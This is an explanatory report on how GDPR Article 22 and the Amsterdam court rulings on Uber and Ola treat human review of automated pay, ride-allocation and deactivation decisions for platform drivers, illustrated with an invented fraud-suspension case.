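# Human review of algorithmic management decisions in platform work

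## How platforms manage workers by software, and where a person can step in

Ride-hailing and delivery companies use software to do much of a manager's work, including deciding who may keep working. Human review means that a person makes such a decision or checks it afterwards. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted significant decisions made by software alone. Judges in Amsterdam have examined whether Uber's staff really made the decisions to close drivers' accounts. A 2024 EU directive adds rules specific to platforms.

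A platform is a company that organises paid work through an app or website. Uber and Ola do this for taxi rides, and Deliveroo and Glovo do it for meals. Taxi rides account for 39% of what people earn through platforms in the EU and deliveries for 24%, according to the Council of the EU's *Spotlight on digital platform workers in the EU*. The rest comes from cleaning, care, accounting, design and small online tasks.

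Nobody knows exactly how many people do this work. The usual figure for the EU, about 43 million, began as a forecast. The Council of the EU counted 28.3 million in 2022 and expected 43 million in 2025, and in May 2025 it still described the increase as expected. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives 43 million as the present number, while the European Labour Authority's *Undeclared work and bogus self-employment in the platform economy* calls it an estimate.

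Representative surveys point to far fewer platform workers than 43 million, which is the upper end of an old forecast. They put platform work at 2–5% of EU employment, about the scale of temporary agency work, according to *Online platform work in the European Union*, a 2026 report from Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions. A strict threshold of hours cannot explain the gap, because the 2022 pilot survey in Eurostat's *Employment statistics* counted anyone who had done a single hour of platform work in the past year and still found only 3% of people aged 15 to 64. That would be eight or nine million people if the share held across the Union. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/668* (2025) adds questions on platform work to the EU labour force survey for 2026, and the answers should narrow the range.

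### Software in the manager's place

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) lists its functions: allocating tasks, pricing single jobs, fixing schedules, giving instructions, evaluating work, offering incentives and applying "adverse treatment", including penalties. The directive describes it as the standard way of running a platform. It is less common in ordinary workplaces. In the survey behind Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17% of workers reported that a computer program monitors their performance to a large or some extent, and 16% that one allocates their tasks.

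Much of this management can't be traced to a single decision. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers whose invitations from clients gradually decline. The cause may be a lower search ranking, weak demand or a change in their own profile, but the freelancer sees only the lack of work. Deactivation, the blocking of a worker's account, is easier to identify because it happens at a known moment and the worker notices at once. It is temporary if it can lapse or the platform can lift it, and permanent if it ends the worker's relationship with the platform.

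### A fraud suspension, from trip data to final answer

Tomasz is an invented driver who works full-time for a ride-hailing platform. In one week he carries the same passenger three times, a hotel worker going home from late shifts. On the third trip his phone loses its signal in a tunnel, and the recorded route jumps two kilometres. Both events are innocent, but the repeated trips resemble collusion between driver and rider, and the jump resembles GPS spoofing, in which someone feeds the app a false location. Uber names both kinds of fraud among its problems.

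Platforms rarely disclose how they use such data to decide whom to block. *Mastermind* (Diao and Geracioti, 2017) described the fraud engine that Uber ran at the time. The account is nine years old and deals with riders as much as drivers, so it shows how such a system can work but doesn't prove what Uber runs today.

In Mastermind, an event such as a login or a trip request set off a check. The software collected facts about the user, such as the number of ride requests in the last hour, and passed them to machine-learning models, which returned risk scores. It then applied rules to the facts and scores. Each rule was a list of conditions, with thresholds that could differ from city to city, and was triggered only if every condition was true. For Tomasz, the conditions might be the same rider more than twice in seven days, a location jump of over a kilometre, and a risk score above a set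 value, all of which he meets.

Mastermind's output was an action that depended on the level of risk. It slowed the user's ride requests at moderate risk to allow time for analysis, and at high risk it could refuse the request and ban the user. It ran 300 complex rules in 30 milliseconds.

Human analysts wrote the rules, tested them in a mode that logged results without affecting anyone, and then switched them on. In Uber's *Project RADAR*, the software detects the start of a fraud attack and also generates the rule, and the company describes the system as having "humans in the loop". But an analyst who approves a rule has not seen Tomasz's trips or made a decision about him.

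Diao and Geracioti report that most rules worked for several weeks, until fraudsters adapted and the rules caught more innocent users. The team planned to send cases to manual review when confidence in a rule was too low. Wrongful blocks could also come from missing data, as well as from bad judgements about behaviour. The programming language Python treated an empty value as less than one, so a rule to ban anyone scoring below one would have banned people whose data was missing. The engineers disallowed such comparisons.

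At 23:40 the rule triggers a suspension and the app logs Tomasz out. In a standard message, the platform tells him that it has detected irregular activity and suspended his account, but does not mention a specific trip. He presses the appeal button, explains about the hotel and the tunnel, and attaches a note from the passenger. Four days later the platform tells him in a second message that it has reviewed his case and that its decision is final. He cannot tell whether anyone opened the note.

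### Three forms of human review

An employee could have looked at the trips and decided whether to suspend the driver before the block took effect. This is a *prior human decision*, one that a person makes before the measure takes effect. The employee might have noticed that the gap in the route began at the tunnel entrance. However, waiting for a person to decide lets a real fraudster keep collecting money, and Uber had built Mastermind to act in a fraction of a second.

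*Later human review* means that a person re-examines a measure that has already taken effect, usually because the worker asks. The reviewer of Tomasz's appeal has his account of events, which the software lacked. But the reviewer starts from a decision the company has already made, and Tomasz earns nothing while he waits.

In *system oversight*, people periodically check how the software treats workers as a group. They look at how many suspended drivers the platform later reinstates, which rules flagged them, and whether night drivers trip a rule more often than day drivers. Such a check can expose a bad rule that would remain in place after a hundred separate appeals, though it does not in itself restore Tomasz's account. Testing a new rule only for the fraud it catches is narrower, because the analyst does not check how the rule affects workers.

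### Why deactivation weighs so much

Tomasz's income stopped at 23:40, before anyone had established that he had done anything wrong. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a study carried out with a drivers' union in Washington State, describes deactivation as firing people who lack legal protection against unfair dismissal because the law treats them as independent contractors.

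The position in Europe is similar for most platform workers. By the Council's figures, 93% are self-employed and 7% are employees. The European Pillar of Social Rights, a set of principles that EU leaders proclaimed in 2017, promises workers facing dismissal an explanation, reasonable notice, access to impartial dispute resolution and redress if the dismissal is unjustified. Self-employed drivers usually have to rely on their contracts with the platform instead. The Council thinks that about five million of the self-employed are probably misclassified and should count as employees, but a misclassified driver may have to establish his employment status before he can challenge a decision about his account.

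Some workers lose more than others when a platform suspends them. Platform work is generally a second source of income, and in one EU survey cited by Eurofound, only about 20% of platform workers had it as their main job. A temporary suspension can leave those workers without a wage for weeks, even if the platform later admits its mistake.

Such mistakes are not rare. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite a Washington study in which platforms overturned 80% of the deactivations that drivers appealed. Simet and Bacciarelli report a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers had lost access to an account at least once through an algorithm, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. Neither figure is an error rate for all suspensions, because drivers with a good case are probably more likely to appeal and the survey relies on workers' own reports. Both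 figures also come from the United States. Still, if wrongful suspensions were rare, it would take a very large bias to produce figures this high.

### What Article 22 GDPR requires

The GDPR protects people whose personal data a company processes, so Tomasz can invoke it whether he is an employee or self-employed. Article 22 covers fully automated decisions.

Under paragraph 1, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which Europe's data protection regulators adopted together, treat this right as a general prohibition that binds the company whether or not Tomasz takes any action.

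Paragraph 2 has three exceptions. A company may let software decide alone:

- if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- if the person has given explicit consent.

A platform will naturally rely on the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. The Working Party read that exception narrowly, because an automated decision is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well. It accepted that volume can make routine human involvement impractical, for example when an employer has to sift tens of thousands of job applications. The GDPR's recitals mention fraud prevention as something a law could authorise software to handle, but it is not a separate exception.

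Under paragraph 3, a company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. If the company relies on a specific law, that law must provide the protection. Another paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, in these decisions.

This structure gives each form of human review a different legal role. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), distinguishes intervention before a decision from review after it. If a person intervenes meaningfully before the decision, the decision is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. If nobody does, the platform needs an exception, and under the contract and consent exceptions it owes the worker human review afterwards. On the Working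 Party's reading, even a careful appeal cannot make a block lawful if no exception covered it. Article 22 does not expressly require system oversight. For platforms, that duty comes from the 2024 directive.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, under which the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first compromise draft among the member states dropped the idea. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026 and that Parliament expects to have its own in February. The existing article therefore still applies.

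### More than a "token gesture"

Since a person's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22's prohibition, a company has a reason to add a person to the process and change nothing else. The Article 29 Working Party said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

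The same standard applies to a review after a decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, also applies the "token gesture" test to the safeguards in paragraph 3, and asks for a thorough assessment that includes anything the worker has added, which in Tomasz's case is the passenger's note. The Dutch authority gives the example of an algorithm that flags an exceptionally high amount as fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, a mistake that a human assessor would quickly recognise.

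The guidelines are advice to companies and regulators and do not bind courts. It is also hard for an outsider to check whether a platform has carried out a real review or only rubber-stamped the decision, which means formally approving the software's output without assessing it independently. Rubber-stamping can produce the same log entry and the same message to the driver as an hour of genuine review. Tomasz has only the message, and a judge or inspector who asks for more will start with records that the platform itself has kept.

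## Which automated decisions require a person

Ride-hailing software makes hundreds of choices about a driver every month. Article 22 GDPR applies only to those that count as a "decision" and have legal or similarly significant effects. The platform can automate any other choice without needing an exception, and Article 22 gives the driver no right to request human review of it.

Pay and ride allocation are the hard cases because small losses can add up. Few people would call it significant if a driver lost €12 because the software sent one ride to someone else. But if he usually earns €2,500 a month and the software offers him a tenth less work, he loses €250 that month, although no single decision cost him that much. In 2021 and 2023, two Amsterdam courts considered systems of this kind and disagreed about nearly all of them.

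### How large the effect has to be

The GDPR does not define a "similarly significant" effect, but its recitals give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a decision qualifies if it can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if its impact is prolonged or permanent, or, at the extreme, if it leads to exclusion or discrimination.

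These criteria leave a lot of room for interpretation. Both Amsterdam courts relied on them, as Hiessl points out in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (dated 2022 but completed after the 2023 rulings). The District Court thought that even a temporary block on a driver's account for suspected fraud fell below the threshold, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

### The Ola case

In June and August 2020, three UK drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company based in Bangalore, asked for the personal data it held on them. They wanted to check the data and hoped to show that Ola's software controlled them as an employer would. Ola sent some files, but the drivers considered them incomplete and took its Dutch company to court in Amsterdam.

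The drivers relied on Article 15 GDPR, the right of access, which includes a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. They did not ask the judges to reverse a decision or put a person in charge of one. To apply Article 15, the judges had to work out which of Ola's systems made decisions within the meaning of Article 22.

On 11 March 2021, the District Court ruled that Ola's *fraud probability score* and *earnings profile* were both profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour. The score estimated from a driver's data how likely he was to cheat, and the profile sorted drivers into segments and influenced which work they received. The court ordered Ola to disclose the data behind both. But profiling does not in itself amount to a decision with significant effects. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain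 in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that the drivers had not proved such effects for the earnings profile or ride allocation, although the court accepted that these systems had some influence on their behaviour. Ola did not have to disclose more data on ride allocation. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the case, the judges thought that a document on Ola's data processing already gave drivers enough information.

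Only Ola's automatic deductions passed the test. When Ola's software classed a ride as invalid, it deducted a penalty from the driver's earnings. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers*, Ola's own explanation showed that no person intervened beforehand. The court considered the penalty significant because it affected the driver's rights under his agreement with Ola. Ola therefore had to tell the drivers the main criteria for the decision and the part each played in it. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had recognised such a right before.

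On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned much of this. It considered what a driver needs to make a living on a platform and concluded that a system has a significant effect if it determines his income or access to work. Ride allocation and the earnings profile met that test, as well as the deductions. The court had examples of such effects in the Ola and Uber cases it decided that day, which included drivers whom the companies had suspended, removed or stopped offering rides.

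The fraud score mattered for the same reason. Hiessl describes how Ola stopped allocating rides to certain drivers it suspected of fraud and did not tell them. Such a driver still has an account, so he may blame a quiet week and never learn that there was a decision he could contest.

Both courts left out one system, Guardian, which alerted Ola's staff to irregularities that might indicate a safety problem. A staff member then checked by telephone. Hiessl suggests that this call makes Guardian comparable to a decision with meaningful human involvement. One could also argue that an alert is not a decision. On either view, the answer would change if Ola automatically suspended drivers after an alert, without a call.

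### The Uber transparency case

A group of Uber drivers in the United Kingdom brought a parallel claim, which both courts decided on the same days as the Ola claim. The Uber claim concerned three systems. *Batched matching* collects ride requests and available drivers for a few seconds and pairs them as a group, so the nearest driver may not get the ride. *Upfront pricing* calculates the fare, and with it the driver's pay, before the trip starts. The third system calculated drivers' average ratings from passengers' scores.

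In the District Court the drivers lost on matching because they had not adequately explained why it had a legal or significant effect on them. That is a separate question from whether a person was involved in it. Uber read the ruling more broadly, saying in a statement to the *Financial Times*, which the UK Human Rights Blog reproduces, that the court had confirmed that its dispatch system "does not equate to automated decision-making".

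The Court of Appeal found that matching and pricing met the test because they determine how much work a driver gets and what it pays. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) and *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) also list driver ratings among the automated decisions. Hiessl's system-by-system account does not mention ratings, and the court's reasons are harder to trace for ratings than for pay.

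| System | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ola: automatic deductions | Within Article 22 | Within Article 22 | Penalties cut earnings and affect rights under the contract |
| Ola: fraud probability score | Profiling, but outside Article 22 | Within Article 22 | Suspected drivers could lose ride offers |
| Ola: earnings profile | Profiling, but outside Article 22 | Within Article 22 | It influences work and income |
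| Ola: ride allocation | Outside | Within Article 22 | A driver without rides has no income |
| Ola: Guardian alerts | Outside | Outside | The system only notifies staff |
| Uber: batched matching | Outside | Within Article 22 | It determines access to work |
| Uber: upfront pricing | Outside | Within Article 22 | It determines pay |
| Uber: average ratings | Ratings data to be disclosed | Within Article 22, according to Lomas and Biber | Less clear |

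A German ruling from February 2023 helps to show why income mattered so much. The Administrative Court in Hanover examined the software that moves Amazon's warehouse employees between work areas and tasks. Although the software does this without human involvement, the court did not discuss Article 22, and Hiessl infers that the judges considered the effect too small. The same kind of automated decision can be minor for a warehouse employee on an hourly wage, who earns the same after being moved to another aisle, but serious for a platform driver paid by the ride, who earns nothing while he waits.

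### When the score is already the decision

In a case about credit, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, addressed the argument that a score is not a decision because someone may or may not act on it. A platform might make the same argument about a fraud score.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. In 2018, a woman who had been refused a loan after a bad score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, treating the rest as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. If that were right, she could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have owed her one.

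The Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had proposed nearly the same answer in March of that year. According to Biber, Pikamäe reasoned that the effect on the person is what matters. If the score settles in advance what a bank will do, the bank's own step is a formality. A narrower reading would have left a gap in the GDPR's protection.

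The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had only the Advocate General's opinion when it ruled on Ola. The later SCHUFA judgment supports its treatment of the fraud score, with the reservation that SCHUFA passed its scores to other companies, whereas a platform usually calculates the score, knows how it works and acts on it. But the judgment's reasoning about the effect on the person also applies within a single company. If a high score is enough to stop Tomasz's ride offers, the step that follows the score does nothing to help him.

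Whether staff "draw strongly" on a score is a question of fact. Suppose a platform refers every driver with a fraud score above 0.9 to its employees, who suspend 98 out of 100. This could mean that the score effectively made the decisions, or that the score is very accurate and the employees investigated every case carefully. To tell which, one would have to know what else the employees looked at and whether it could have changed their minds. If they suspended only 40 out of 100 after going through the trips, the score would look more like a way of choosing whom to investigate.

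Even being selected can have consequences for a person. In 2020 the District Court in The Hague examined SyRI, a Dutch government system that produced risk reports on people who might be committing welfare fraud. Biber notes that the court found that a report had a significant effect on the person's private life, but left open whether it was an automated decision under the GDPR. The court struck down the legislation on human rights grounds instead.

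The Court of Justice returned to automated credit checks on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after such a check. The dispute was about the explanation she could demand, and the judgment does not set out how serious an effect must be for a decision to require a person. For a driver who loses a few rides a week, the Amsterdam appeal rulings are still the closest guide.

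### The exception for contracts

A platform whose system crosses the threshold can still leave the decision to software if automation is necessary for its contract with the driver. The Amsterdam rulings don't settle when automation is necessary. Ola did not invoke this exception for its deductions in the District Court, and the judges saw nothing in the file to support it. The Court of Appeal did not discuss the exception. It held that the drivers, who had asked only for information, had a right to it whether or not the automation was lawful. The privacy policy in the Ola case, as quoted in WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, had limited automated decisions to those necessary for the service or the contract, but repeating the legal test in a policy doesn't show that the system meets it.

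Whether automation is necessary probably depends on the system. No team of dispatchers could pair passengers with drivers across a large city in a few seconds, so there is a strong case that automated matching is necessary. The case is weaker for using an earnings profile in the match, because software can also match people by location and waiting time. It is weakest for deductions, because the ride is already over and payment could wait a day while someone reviews the deduction.

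Where the exception applies, the platform must still give the driver human review after the decision and a chance to contest it. Failing to provide these safeguards is itself a breach. In 2021, the Italian data protection authority accepted that Deliveroo and Glovo might in principle rely on the contract exception, but still found against them because they lacked these safeguards.

A reviewer can easily remedy a deduction by paying the money back. A ride assigned to another driver is harder to remedy because it is over by the time anyone reads the complaint. The reviewer could check the profile of the driver who lost it for errors, correct any, and perhaps compensate him for lost work. Hiessl observes that the case law does not yet explain what meaningful intervention would involve in a business this automated.

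### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold for human review could require a person to approve every ride allocation. Suppose a platform has 10,000 drivers who each complete 15 rides a day. Approving those 150,000 allocations at one minute each would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 full-time jobs. Passengers would have to wait for approval, and reviewers could do little in a minute except accept what the software proposed. That workload would encourage what Biber calls automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system and disregard evidence against it.

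Review on request is far cheaper. If drivers contested 1% of the allocations and each case took ten minutes, about 31 people could handle them, which a large platform can afford. But unless the platform kept separate queues, Tomasz's appeal against his suspension would wait among 1,500 complaints a day about single rides.

A high threshold avoids the queue by leaving pay and allocation to software alone. But if the law required a person only for account closures, a platform could get rid of a driver by sending him no rides, as Ola did with some drivers it suspected. Under the Dutch approach, the driver would also lose his right to an explanation, because the Court of Appeal limited that right to decisions covered by Article 22. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three appeal rulings, criticises this limit. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a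 broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information although the decision was not fully automated.

The Court of Appeal was more persuasive on effects, because drivers live on their total income and the software determines most of it. But its low threshold is workable only if the contract exception is fairly broad. Combined with the Working Party's strict view of what is "necessary", the threshold could make ordinary matching unlawful unless a person approved every ride. The judges did not have to address that result because the case was about access to information.

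One solution is to separate measures that single out a driver from rules that apply to everyone. A deduction, or a fraud score that cuts off someone's ride offers, concerns one person's conduct, and a reviewer can examine the evidence for it. A pricing formula that underpays night drivers is better suited to system oversight, because the fault shows up only when someone compares many trips. Article 22 does not make this distinction. The 2024 directive partly makes it by listing decisions that need a person and separately requiring checks on how the systems affect workers.

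## Whether a person really decided: Uber deactivations in the Amsterdam courts

Permanent deactivation meets the Article 22 threshold with little argument, since it ends the driver's contract and the income from it. The remaining dispute is whether the decision was "solely" automated.

Amsterdam judges ruled three times between February 2021 and April 2023 on whether people at Uber had made the decisions to deactivate drivers, and the answer changed twice. Each result depended largely on which side had failed to dispute the other's claim about Uber's staff or to support its own.

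| Judgment | Drivers | What each side put forward | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District Court, 24 February 2021 | Six | Uber did not appear | Solely automated | Order to restore the accounts and pay compensation |
| District Court, 11 March 2021 | Four | Uber described its review, and the drivers did not contest the description | Meaningful human involvement | No right to the logic behind the decisions |
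| Court of Appeal, 4 April 2023 | The same four | The drivers disputed the review, and Uber could not substantiate it | Solely automated for three drivers, human intervention for one | Right to information for three drivers |

### What the drivers and Uber described

The four drivers, three from the United Kingdom and one from Lisbon, went to court in October 2020 with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union. Uber had accused all of them of fraud. According to Personnel Today, Uber told one London driver that its systems had detected irregular trips, and another that he had used software to manipulate the driver app.

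*Uber judgment*, an account of the appeal by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, describes the messages Uber sent to four drivers it had deactivated. Uber told three of them only that the reason was fraudulent activities, and told the fourth what that driver had supposedly done. It told all four that the decision was final and that they could not be reactivated. The drivers argued that software alone had made the decision, that they had lost a vital source of income, and that Uber had given them no chance to tell their side or contest the outcome.

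Uber denied from the start that software had decided alone. It told the BBC that it had deactivated these drivers only after manual reviews by a specialist team (The Next Web, 2020). In court, Uber said that a program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and sent a signal to the Operational Risk team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, whose staff worked in Kraków. It said internal protocols required them to consider facts and circumstances beyond the software's information and either confirm the fraud or rule it out. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that the staff drew on their own knowledge and experience, and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account.

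Both accounts could be true, since the messages would have read the same with or without a careful review. The drivers could testify that nobody had asked them anything, but they could not know what happened in Kraków. Uber did know, and it described how its staff were supposed to work.

### The reinstatement order of February 2021

The earliest of the three judgments came in a separate case, which the ADCU brought for five British drivers and one Dutch driver. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* describes the case of one driver, Abdifatah Abdalla from London. He said the app had registered two sign-in attempts from different locations, and that Uber accused him of sharing his account but showed him no evidence. A month later Transport for London, the city's transport regulator, revoked his private hire licence, so he could no longer drive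 for competing apps such as Kapten and Bolt either.

Uber did not appear in court, and on 24 February 2021 the judges gave a default judgment. In default cases, a Dutch court normally grants the claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded. The court declared that the decisions were solely automated, annulled them and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts, with a penalty of €5,000 per day of delay, up to €50,000. Computer Weekly reported total compensation of just under €99,000. The €150,000 figure in ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) also covers fines, apparently including the maximum penalty.

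The judgment became public only on 14 April. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) mistakenly gives that as the date of the ruling. It also treats this case, number C/13/696010, and the case of the four drivers from London and Lisbon as one, although they ended differently.

Uber said it first heard of the judgment on 8 April. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber respond to ADCU Dutch court ruling* (2021), it planned to apply to have the judgment set aside on the ground that nobody had served it on a board member in person, as Dutch procedure requires after a default. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told Computer Weekly that bailiffs had delivered both the summons and the judgment to Uber's Amsterdam headquarters, and that he had warned the company before suing. In *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers*,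 the union ADCU complained that the deadline had passed and Uber had neither restored the accounts nor paid. The outcome of Uber's application is unclear, as Hiessl's overview of the litigation two years later mentions the company's complaint but no ruling on it.

This judgment is weak evidence about Uber's reviews. The court accepted the drivers' account because nobody appeared to contest it, and Uber could fairly say that the judges had not considered its defence.

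The case over Abdalla's licence is more informative. On 12 April the City of London Magistrates' Court ordered Transport for London to give it back. The court concluded that "no investigation has taken place" and criticised the regulator's readiness to accept what Uber had supplied. Transport for London replied that it always asks for the evidence behind an operator's decision and reviews it. If the magistrates were right, Transport for London took away Abdalla's licence because of Uber's accusation without anyone there investigating it, even though it is a separate organisation with its own staff and legal duties.

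### March 2021: a description that nobody contested

Fifteen days after the default judgment, the same court decided the case of the four drivers. This time Uber took part and described its team, the protocols and the unanimous vote. The judges accepted this description and concluded that the decisions involved meaningful human intervention. The drivers therefore had no right to an explanation of the software's logic, but the court ordered Uber to give two of them access to the data it had used against them.

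Gellert and colleagues point out that the drivers had not contested Uber's account of its risk team, and under Dutch civil procedure an uncontested statement counts as proven. The court had not itself examined how thorough the reviews were.

That rule works well when both parties know the facts. A buyer who never received the goods can say so. A driver in Lisbon doesn't know what an employee in Kraków did, so he can only say that he doesn't believe the description and explain why. The drivers could perhaps have done more of that in 2021, but they could not have described what the reviewers had looked at.

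Gellert and colleagues considered the case clear-cut at the time because a whole team had taken the decisions. That gives too much weight to the number of people. If the first employee approves whatever the software flags, and the second approves whatever the first has approved, neither has exercised any judgement. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, the test is whether anyone had actual influence on the result, which the number of people involved cannot establish. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, a conference paper from the University of Amsterdam, found errors in the March rulings that needed correction on appeal, and argued that courts are indispensable in removing procedural barriers for people who use their data rights.

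Uber took the ruling as confirmation that its processes had "meaningful human involvement", and a month later cited it against the default judgment. Strictly, the court had found only that Uber's processes met the standard if they worked as Uber described.

### April 2023: Uber has to support its account

The Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. The deactivation ruling is ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, as Metikoš's commentary shows. WageIndicator lists it under the number of a parallel case. The entry's "Ruling" section gives the District Court's view that all the decisions involved meaningful human intervention, which the appeal judges rejected for those three drivers.

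Hiessl notes that only the appeal court explained how it assessed human involvement. Following the Working Party's guidelines, it required the decision-maker to have the necessary qualifications, information and competence, and to consider all the relevant sources. Uber described two specialists who look at all the circumstances and can rule out fraud, which arguably met this standard too. The court therefore could not have reached its result by applying the standard alone.

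The larger change was in what Uber had to show. In Dutch law, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it, so the drivers would have had to prove that there was no meaningful review. As Hiessl explains, the court allowed them to begin with a prima facie case, one that is convincing unless the other side answers it. They could build it from what they knew, which was that Uber had accused them without giving details, had called its decision final, and had not contacted them beforehand. Uber then had to rebut that case to a stricter standard than usual. Because it did not, the court treated the drivers' claim as proven.

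Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University weblog, raise the question of whether this partially reverses the burden of proof. "Partially" seems right, because under a full reversal Uber would have had to prove that its review was real even if the drivers had offered nothing, whereas here they first had to make their claim plausible. Hiessl considers this important for similar cases, because workers will rarely know how a company reviews its decisions but can usually say whether anyone heard them.

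Uber's rebuttal failed because it did not explain specifically how its employees influenced the decisions about the three drivers. The judges saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or given them a chance to respond. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's objection that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków team spoke to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. It concluded that Uber had not shown the staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

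Uber said it had interviewed the remaining driver before deactivating him, and nobody disputed this. The court found that enough to make actual human intervention plausible, so he lost. Somewhat oddly, he had no right to an explanation of the automated part of the process because a person had been involved, while the drivers Uber had never heard were entitled to one.

Whether a reviewer spoke to the driver is also an imperfect test of the review. An employee can call a driver, listen and still close the account as planned. A reviewer may not need to call at all if the driver's phone contains a program whose only use is to fake its location, since that evidence may settle the matter. But when the accusation concerns irregular trips, often only the driver knows the innocent explanation, as with Tomasz's three rides with the hotel worker. A reviewer who never asks the driver about such trips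 misses a large part of the evidence, however long he spends on the file.

### What to ask a platform for

The court's objections concerned contact with drivers, the qualifications of staff and examples of their work. Together with the Working Party's standard and Uber's own description of its process, they suggest what an inspector, a judge or a union with access to records could request from any platform:

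- The complete files of a number of deactivations, which the assessor selects and the platform does not. Each should contain the software's signal, a log of what else the reviewer opened and when, and reasons that the reviewer wrote down at the time.
- Every contact with the driver before the final decision, including the questions, the answers and anything the reviewer did to check those answers.
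- The reviewers' training, experience and languages, and what they know about the places where the drivers work.
- The rules on who may clear a driver. If a reviewer needs a manager's approval to lift a block but not to make it permanent, the process pushes towards closure.
- For a fixed period, the number of drivers whom the software flagged, whom the platform blocked temporarily, whom reviewers cleared and whose accounts they closed, separately for each type of fraud.
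- Actual cases in which a reviewer rejected the software's conclusion, with the fact that changed the result.
- The number of cases each reviewer handles in a day.
- Where two people must agree, how often they disagreed, and whether the second could see the first one's conclusion before deciding.

The file should also include the protocol, but the protocol is weak evidence without the other records. Suppose Tomasz's platform has copied Uber's rule that two employees must agree. In one possible file, the first reviewer compared the recorded route with a map and saw that the gap began at the tunnel entrance, and the second wrote to Tomasz about the passenger. Another file contains only the fraud signal and two approvals, at 09:14 and 09:15. Both files comply with the two-employee rule, but only the first contains evidence of a review.

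Platforms could easily extract from their systems how often two reviewers disagree, which is a useful figure. Suppose each reviewer would clear one flagged driver in ten. If they judged independently, they would disagree in 18% of cases (9% where only the first would clear the driver, and 9% where only the second would). The true figure should be lower, possibly much lower, because they look at the same facts. But if they never disagreed in 2,000 cases, an assessor should find out whether the second reviewer does anything except confirm the first one's decision.

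The share of drivers whom reviewers clear is ambiguous without the case files. If a platform suspends 98 of every 100 drivers its software flags, the software may be accurate, or the reviewers may be approving its flags without really deciding. Ideally, the files an assessor reads should include cases in which the driver later turned out to be innocent.

A platform can also adapt to such requests. Once staff know that inspectors look for written reasons, they will write them, perhaps using the same paragraph each time. Comparing the notes with the access log helps, because a reviewer who claims to have studied the route should have opened the map. Platforms may object that these files reveal how they detect fraud. Uber argued this against giving the drivers information, and the argument has some merit when the recipient might be a fraudster. It is much weaker against an inspector who reads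 the files in confidence.

### What the ruling left open

The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its reviews were more than a symbolic act in the cases of three drivers. It did not establish what the Kraków team did in other cases, and could not have done so from this evidence. The three were not a random sample either, because the union ADCU and its partners had chosen them for a test case. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in the agency's database on platform work, overstates the judgment by recording a finding that the reviews "are only a symbolic act". ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* uses similar words.

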